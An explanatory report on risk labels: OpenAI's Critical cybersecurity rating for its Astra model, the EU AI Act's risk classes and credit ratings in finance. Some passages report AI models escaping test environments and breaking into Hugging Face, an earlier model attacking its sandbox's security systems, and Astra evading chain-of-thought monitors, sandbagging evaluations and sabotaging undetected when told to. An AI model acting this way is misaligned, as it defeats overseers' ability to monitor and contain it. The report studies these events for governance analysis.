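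Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working exploits. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that version, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

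The expert-led assessments come closer to the definition of Critical. Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that required only opening an HTML file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra에 대한* (2026), an article on a Korean developer forum, estimates that a skilled researcher needs weeks to find one unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to build a complete attack from it.

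A model meets the Critical threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. In its announcement, OpenAI described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. Two systems are few to count as "many", though each may run on a very large number of computers. A model can also meet the threshold by devising and carrying out a novel attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The announcement describes no test of this ability.

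OpenAI therefore leaned toward the higher label when interpreting its evidence, whereas Karnofsky described pressure in the opposite direction at Anthropic. The Critical label rests more on judgment than the High label for GPT-5.3-Codex did. OpenAI named test thresholds for High but none for Critical in the announcement, and a perfect score on a benchmark can't show how far Astra is above a threshold.

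The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, checked part of this with three sets of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems grouped by predicted difficulty, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The results confirm that Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, but they don't establish that it passed the Critical threshold, which OpenAI did not define by a FrontierCyber score. OpenAI was also disclosing the two V8 zero-days to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. For the complete attacks on the browser and operating system, OpenAI's announcement provides only the company's own account.

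### A definition that became easier to meet

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a stricter definition of Critical, and a different rule for what followed from it.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits of all severity levels | "across all software projects" | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Alternative way to qualify | Novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | The same |
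| Further development | Only if mitigations bring the rating down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Deployment | Only if mitigations bring the rating down to medium | Allowed once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |

The exploit condition in the 2023 wording was close to useless as a trigger, because nobody could show that a model can break all software. Read literally, a model that could defeat every major browser and operating system but failed on one obscure program would not have met it. Such a model could still have qualified as Critical through novel end-to-end attacks.

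Astra's published results suggest that OpenAI would have rated the model high, not Critical, under its 2023 definitions. The results almost exactly match the 2023 definition of high, which required "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help. OpenAI's example was an attack on an iPhone that works without the owner clicking anything.

This is a counterexample to the suspicion that companies revise thresholds only to escape them. OpenAI made its most burdensome label easier to reach sixteen months before it had a model that reached it. However, it did not draw attention to the new wording for Critical cybersecurity, which is not among the twelve changes listed in the 2025 framework's change log. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had advised readers not to rely on that log because it was incomplete. OpenAI also kept part of its old explanation of the risk, which still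 refers to exploits "for all software" but now says these "could" lead to catastrophe, where the 2023 version said "would".

The same revision lowered the threshold and relaxed the deployment rule, so the public saw a more alarming label on a model that had to meet a more flexible condition for release.

### What "halt further development" required

For Critical cybersecurity, the only instruction in the 2025 framework's safeguards column is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's appendix on safeguards gives examples only for High, and its list of security practices is for "High capability models".

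OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines Tier 3 cyber risk in nearly the same words used for Critical, but OpenAI attaches no safeguards specific to that tier.

OpenAI published its written standard for Critical in stages, through blog posts. On 7 August it listed the kinds of controls it was putting in place, and on 18 August it gave more detail on research and training. It required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and network controls designed so that a single breach would not open a route to the internet. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm.

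On 1 September OpenAI published goals for critical-capability safeguards and, on the same day, announced that it had met them. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing zero-days for hardened critical systems or carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself.

OpenAI had expected, though not promised, to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the document. By 19 August it had replaced the framework with newer posts among the featured items on its safety page, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy pages. The 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

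It is harder to decide whether OpenAI broke the instruction to halt. After 7 August, it continued some Astra training and evaluation that met the new controls. OpenAI can argue that the instruction applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and that it had found only that Astra might have done so. It can also point out that it had to "specify" the safeguards, not publish them, and an internal standard may have existed earlier. The framework partly supports the wait. It allows the Safety Advisory Group to ask for more research before deciding on a label, and if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, it commits OpenAI only to starting work on safeguards.

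But OpenAI had treated the same finding differently with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it labelled High straight away. The *Frontier Governance Framework* even cites this practice as an example of OpenAI's caution. If OpenAI had followed it on 7 August, Astra would have become Critical at once, and the instruction to halt would have applied while the company was still putting the controls in place. By the time OpenAI applied the label, it had restarted its largest training run and was ready to declare the safeguards sufficient. It never officially had a Critical model without also claiming to have adequate safeguards for it, so the instruction to halt, the strictest sentence in the framework, never formally took effect.

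The press generally described the rule more loosely than it is written. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow down Astra's development as its framework required, and Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing. "Slow down" and "pausing" both describe what OpenAI did better than "halt" does.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, describes a hypothetical scenario in which staff forecast that a model still in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until mitigations are in place, and an outside auditor must confirm that they work before further development can take the model to critical. OpenAI published no such forecast for Astra, and its evaluations probably detected the capability only after the model had acquired it.

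OpenAI also used the same test for release as at the level below, writing that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected in 2025 that this phrase sounds both necessary and sufficient at any dangerous level of capability, so it doesn't explain what a particular level requires. A stricter written standard for Critical, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, would have given outsiders something to check. Another possibility is a safety case for training, in which a developer argues in advance that a run will be safe.

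In September 2026, OpenAI defended the release by citing its own safeguards. It did not rely on the clause about rivals, which Fortune (2025) had described as a way for OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk".

### How much the gate did

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and weeks later it made its finding about Astra. Its accounts differ somewhat on which reason led to which measure.

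| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Stopping model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident and Astra together (18 August); hardening its systems after the incident (1 September) |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Possible Critical capability |
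| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical capability |
| Limiting access to advanced cybersecurity functions | Astra's cyber capabilities |

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But Axios reported that earlier in the week of the Astra finding, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The best-known measure, the two-week pause, is therefore weak evidence that the gate had an effect. The measures specific to Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI connected them directly to the possible label and dated the monitoring rule to 7 August.

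OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, described the time needed to meet the new requirements as "how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI had not previously paused AI development over safety, according to Fortune.

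OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for Anthropic, its main competitor. Four days before the 18 August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought the effort was legitimate, but that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had recently left. A company worried about losing its researchers might have paused under a different framework or without one.

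The case that the gate improved monitoring is stronger. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin covered the briefing). OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had the safeguards it needed but had failed to apply them internally. A label that requires safeguards during development addresses that failure, and on 7 August it led OpenAI to monitor every Astra run that used tools.

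Astra's safeguards seem better than those for earlier models, though most of the evidence is OpenAI's own. In the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so the classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals matter a great deal.

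OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These tests resemble a requirement in OpenAI's 2023 framework, dropped in 2025, for dependable evidence that a model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

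On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that it had seen no sign of the model concealing messages in ordinary text. But OpenAI relied on this kind of monitoring as its second layer of defence against a misaligned model. The findings also make it harder to interpret a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but a model that puts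 less incriminating information in its reasoning could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

A critic could fairly conclude that OpenAI fitted the process to a release it already wanted, because it chose when to apply the label, wrote the standard while preparing the launch, and judged its own compliance. But the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have released the model on 3 September regardless of what it found, and the delay led to protections that Astra would probably have lacked in July. The gate seems to have affected how OpenAI prepared for the release more than whether it went ahead.

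### How people read "Critical"

Some news reports treated the Critical rating as settled before OpenAI had made it. On 18 August, when OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, Fortune reported that the company had determined that the model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The next day, almost two weeks before the designation, eWeek ran a headline about models reaching the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) more carefully explained that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. However, it listed persuasion among the framework's risk categories, though OpenAI had removed that category in 2025.

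After the release, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) accurately described a capability threshold and the restrictions that came with it. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, called it a "risk threshold". The distinction between capability and risk matters more for Astra than it did for models with lower labels. OpenAI's Critical label describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access. The version on general sale refuses much of that work, and OpenAI argued that it was safer in several respects than its predecessor, which was rated High. If OpenAI is right, someone who read the label as a measure of the product's danger would rank the two models in the wrong order.

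The Korean forum article told developers that OpenAI's announcement was mainly about a rating decision, not a boast about performance. It then discussed the gaps in a system where companies rate themselves.

It is harder to establish how ordinary customers interpreted the word "Critical", but the rating's main effect on most of them was more frequent interruptions. OpenAI warned that the new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user might have to review an action before the model could continue, while a task running through the API would stop.

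### Whether the label was publicity

A label for dangerous capability can also serve as advertising. OpenAI announced the Critical rating alongside a perfect benchmark score, two days before it put the model on sale. Mathrubhumi reported the label immediately after saying that Astra had "aced" the benchmark, much as if it were listing two achievements. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, according to Axios, and investors may take "Critical" as proof of a technical lead.

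None of this shows that OpenAI applied the label for publicity. A company that wanted only attention could have published the test results without delaying Astra or taking on the monitoring. The label also committed OpenAI to protections during development and exposed it to questions about why it was selling such a model at all. Publicity is more plausibly a side benefit that makes a high label less unwelcome than the usual account of gates assumes.

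That benefit is likely to be greatest in cybersecurity, because security companies want to buy the capability that the label describes. No legitimate customer would choose a chatbot for its ability to help a novice make a pathogen. Once a company has built the safeguards for one Critical model, applying the label to the next is less of a burden and still attracts attention.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of the label

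OpenAI released Astra despite rating it Critical, the company's highest level. Suppose a later version had the same cyber capabilities but was less reliable at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI could hold it back under the framework, because a developer can cite a model's alignment as a safeguard, and a failed alignment test weakens that claim. The company has also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. But it has no public scale for alignment like High and Critical, so both versions would have the same label, and outsiders could not use it to tell which was less ready for release.

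Astra's existing label also had to cover new uses. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, and described them as built on existing capabilities. An always-on agent gives a misaligned model more opportunities to act, even if the model's capabilities and rating stay the same.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical too. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. CNA reported OpenAI's claims that researchers had used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Firefox claim has some outside confirmation because Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified all 81 flaws as high severity and began releasing fixes.

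These figures are better evidence of "many hardened real-world critical systems" than the two attacks in the Astra announcement, but they cover only a few programs, and OpenAI's researchers were using the model as a tool. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and planned to extend it to all approved customers of that tier within weeks. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same label, although OpenAI trained Astra to refuse much of the work it built GPT-6 Cyber to do.

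## Risk classes in the European Union's AI Act

OpenAI wrote its own definition of Critical, tested Astra against it and decided that its safeguards were good enough. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead puts two risk labels into law. "High-risk" applies to an AI system that its provider, the company putting it on the market, intends for a sensitive use such as screening job applicants. "Systemic risk" applies to an unusually capable general-purpose model, which developers can build into many different products. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a jet engine that could power many kinds of machines.

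Neither label corresponds to the ones companies use. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, but that rating doesn't make the model "high-risk" under the Act. A simple program that ranks CVs can be high-risk even if it has no hacking ability.

| | High-risk | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | An AI system | A general-purpose model |
| Depends on | Intended use | Capability, which the Act presumes from training compute |
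| Way out | The provider's own documented finding | An argument that the Commission must accept |
| Before release | Conformity assessment | No approval needed |
| Duties apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists most of the uses that make a system high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it helps keep such a product safe.

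Providers can't sell a high-risk system until they have completed a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, explains that outside assessors currently handle only the biometric systems on that list. A company that makes hiring software therefore decides whether its product is high-risk and, if so, whether it meets the requirements.

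The label depends on the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, so a provider could try to avoid it by describing the product differently. The Commission tries to limit this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the label by putting a human in the loop or by splitting one high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is also not enough if the marketing promotes them, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

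### Exempting one's own system

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk label if its provider finds that it poses no significant risk of harm because its role is limited. The system might carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

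A tool that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

The provider can use the exemption without permission, but it must document its assessment before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to national authorities if they ask. An earlier draft of the Omnibus apparently dropped the registration duty, according to a summary from the legislative tracker BILL, but the adopted text kept it in a simpler form.

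Registration improves on how AI companies handle rule-outs. When a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, outsiders can examine only what the developer chooses to publish. Under the Act, authorities will have a list of the systems whose providers exempted themselves. But the list won't include a system whose provider described its purpose in a way that kept it outside Annex III.

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk label. An AI system now counts as a product's safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely for convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't count, even inside a regulated product. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

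A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by launching early. The Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigns, even those that would make the system safer. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities.

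Because the duties have been postponed, there is little evidence about the label's effects. A company can say today how it would classify its products, but its answer has no consequences yet. Researchers cannot measure what share of listed systems providers exempt, or how often authorities disagree with the providers, until the duties apply.

### The compute line

A general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes it has these if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the rule that includes the 2026 amendments, still gives that figure.

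Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it is trained on. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Austria's regulator puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's threshold of 10^26.

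A compute threshold avoids many of the problems with capability labels. Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, and the result doesn't depend on which tests they choose, how well they elicit the model's abilities or how they combine the scores. But compute is only an input, and *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than a less efficient one just above it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* sets a high standard for thresholds, which should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks.

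The Commission can correct the threshold's errors in both directions. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under Article 52, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk given its specific characteristics. Because the Commission decides whether to accept the argument, this exemption is much harder to abuse than the one for high-risk systems, where providers decide for themselves whether they qualify.

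A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties for systemic risk if the modification uses more than a third of the compute threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, assumed that no existing modification was that large. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous while staying well below that limit.

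Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that EU policymakers considered changing the threshold after the Chinese company DeepSeek became prominent in early 2025. By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Their reason was the burden on local firms rather than the danger of the models. But experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, with some justification. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

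A higher compute threshold would remove the label from many ordinary models, but a dangerous model that was trained efficiently could also stay below it more easily. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has cut a training run short to avoid the label, because they have to estimate the training compute of most proprietary models.

### Tiers that developers write for themselves

A developer can release a model that carries the systemic-risk label, but must test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce any risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Most large developers have chosen to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI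 signed the Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

Under the Code, developers divide systemic risks into tiers and set criteria for how much risk they will accept. Each company therefore writes its own set of labels in addition to the single label in the law. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its public summary for the EU and its safety framework under California law.

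OpenAI first tests which tier a model has reached. It then considers how likely and how large the harm would be, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and what safety margin to allow. It promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk, which adds a deployment gate that the systemic-risk label doesn't provide. But the framework gives no figure for acceptable residual risk, so outsiders can't calculate whether a model should have passed.

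OpenAI must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. These conditions may be more useful than the tier, because a regulator can later check whether they have occurred. For its most capable models, the company considers every six months whether its report needs an update. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

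The legal tiers restore a level below High, which OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework. For chemical and biological weapons, Tier 2 closely matches High. Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond a search engine as well as those that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts. OpenAI's 2023 framework might have rated these two groups low and medium. This puts nearly harmless models in the same tier as ones that could give a trained chemist some help.

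A model is in Tier 2 for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded such detection when OpenAI told it to try, but it is unclear how often it would have to succeed to count as doing so "reliably".

The Code is more specific about who is responsible for such judgments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. OpenAI assigns EU oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

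### Manipulation returns without a scale

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. At the time, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe suggested that persuasion might become a regulatory issue instead of a core risk category at OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also reported that some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation voluntary. By August 2026, the Commission listed harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

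Harmful manipulation differs from the older category of persuasion, which covered a model's ability to change people's minds and which OpenAI measured in experiments. The new category covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. A mediocre writer with ten thousand fake accounts could do more of this than a much better writer with only one.

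That difference supports OpenAI's position that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn agreed that the risk is hard to evaluate in advance. But monitoring can't serve as a deployment gate, because it starts only after release.

OpenAI defines no tiers for manipulation and doesn't yet estimate its severity and probability as it does for the other three categories. It attributes this to the "nascency" of the risk area, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI had four levels for persuasion in 2023 and used them to rate GPT-4o. The law has brought back a category for influence over people, but OpenAI's current framework has fewer ways to measure it than the company's first one did.

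### What the Commission has enforced

Until August 2026, the Commission could examine companies' models only if the companies cooperated voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to an agreement on access.

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its evaluations can include access to source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), and it can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer can therefore release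 a systemic-risk model without permission, but the Commission can intervene afterwards. The Commission has limited staff for this work and began enforcement with a team of 36 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says some requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

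On 6 November, the European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still described investigations as a possible later step, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had reported in October that the Commission had opened an investigation into the two companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission was still only asking questions on 24 November, judging by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

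The incidents raised the question of when the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts think that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act starts to apply at about the time containment fails. By contrast, OpenAI's Critical label requires safeguards during development.

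### What a missing label means

A buyer cannot infer that a product is safe because it has no "high-risk" label. Its provider may have exempted it, described its purpose narrowly or put it on sale before the duties began. The product may even be illegal. For example, the Act generally prohibits software that reads employees' emotions at work rather than classifying it as high-risk.

The absence of a "systemic risk" label is more informative, since it usually means the developer trained the model with less than a set amount of compute. Models trained with less compute still tend to be less capable, though more efficient training will weaken this connection. The label also applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model for designing proteins could go unlabelled even if it were very useful to someone developing a weapon.

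The label also doesn't separate dangerous models from merely large ones. Llama 3 405B, from 2024, and Astra both qualify for it by compute or capability, but only Astra can break into a hardened browser on its own. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for uncertainty about general-purpose models. If so, it is reasonable to require developers to investigate a model that has the label, but the label is a poor guide for customers choosing between two such models.

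## Credit ratings written into financial regulation

The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of how companies behave once that label costs them money. There is a long record for credit ratings, which US regulators have been writing into their rules since 1931. A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay.

John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909. On the best-known scale, AAA is the safest grade, D means the borrower has defaulted, and BBB− or higher is "investment grade". *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) traces how ratings acquired legal force. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or better at cost but made them write off part of the value of lower-rated ones. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that were mainly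 speculative and referred banks to the agencies' rating manuals. More than half of the roughly 2,000 listed bonds failed the new test. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after they were on sale, but now issuers needed a rating beforehand.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also began to decide whose ratings counted, by creating a category of approved agencies called "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The economist Lawrence White told the US Senate in 2009 that this category had become a barrier to entry, and that by the end of 2000 only Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch belonged to it. By then ratings affected the investments of many kinds of institution.

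| Institution | What the rating decided |
|---|---|
| National banks | Whether a bond was too speculative to buy |
| Savings associations | Whether a bond counted as investment grade, which took one of the top four grades from at least one approved agency |
| Money market funds | Whether short-term company debt was "second-tier", which from 1991 could make up at most 5% of a fund's assets |
| Insurers | How much capital to hold against a bond, from 0.3% of its value in the best ordinary class to 30% at or near default |

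The insurers' rule was softer than a ban, because an insurer could still buy a risky bond if it set aside more capital.

### Partnoy's regulatory licence

Partnoy argues that such rules turned a good rating into a "regulatory license". An issuer with a good rating can sell its bonds to institutions that otherwise couldn't buy them, or would have to hold more capital if they did. A good rating is therefore worth paying for even if it gives buyers no new information.

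He illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. When shoppers are free to ignore the grades, a company that passes bad meat loses their trust and then its business. Suppose the government then allows people to buy only meat that a few approved companies have graded A. Now everyone needs the grade, whatever they think of it, and the company can pass worse meat as long as it keeps its official approval. As Partnoy (2009) told the SEC after the financial crisis, in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, market participants "must pay" for ratings even when the quality is low, because many issuers can't sell their bonds without them.

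In this account, an inflated rating can be useful without fooling anyone. Partnoy quotes Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, on an agency that inflates the rating of a risky bond for sale to an insurer. The agency and the investment bank earn fees, the issuer raises money, and the insurer avoids a capital charge. McGuire said the agency risks no credibility with investors "because there is no one to be misled". His evidence is more persuasive because he was attacking rules that protected his own employer from competition, although Moody's may have expected to do well without them.

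*Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013) gives a more charitable version. If the law guarantees demand for ratings, agencies don't need to compete on quality, so they may never become very good at analysing risk.

Partnoy's main statistical evidence comes from a Federal Reserve study by Crabbe and Post. It examined the 1991 rule that limited money market funds' holdings of second-tier short-term debt to 5% of their assets. Between June 1990 and February 1991, the extra interest that second-tier borrowers paid rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points. The funds' second-tier holdings fell from 8.2% of assets in late 1989 to 0.01% at the end of 1991, far below the limit. However, these holdings had already fallen to 4.2% in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the rule that July. Several companies had also defaulted on short-term debt and a recession was under way, so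 the rule can't account for the whole change.

### When a rule makes ratings less informative

*Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Investors in the model have rational expectations, meaning they understand the agency's incentives and aren't misled on average. The agency decides how much to spend on finding out which bonds are good. Regulation adds a benefit for anyone who holds a highly rated bond.

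A simplified, invented example shows the mechanism. Every bond must sell for at least 100. Half are good and worth 104 to investors, and half are bad and worth 94. The agency can spend 0.5 to check whether a bond is good, and it collects any value above 100 as its fee.

Without regulation, the agency has to check the bonds it rates. If it rated everything AAA, investors would offer only the average value of 99, and no bond would sell. If it checks and gives AAA only to the good bonds, which are half the total, it earns 4 on each of them. After the cost of checking, that averages 1.5 per bond rated or rejected. A rule could make any AAA bond worth more to a regulated buyer.

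| Extra value of an AAA rating | Profit per bond if the agency checks | Profit per bond if it rates everything AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | No sales |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

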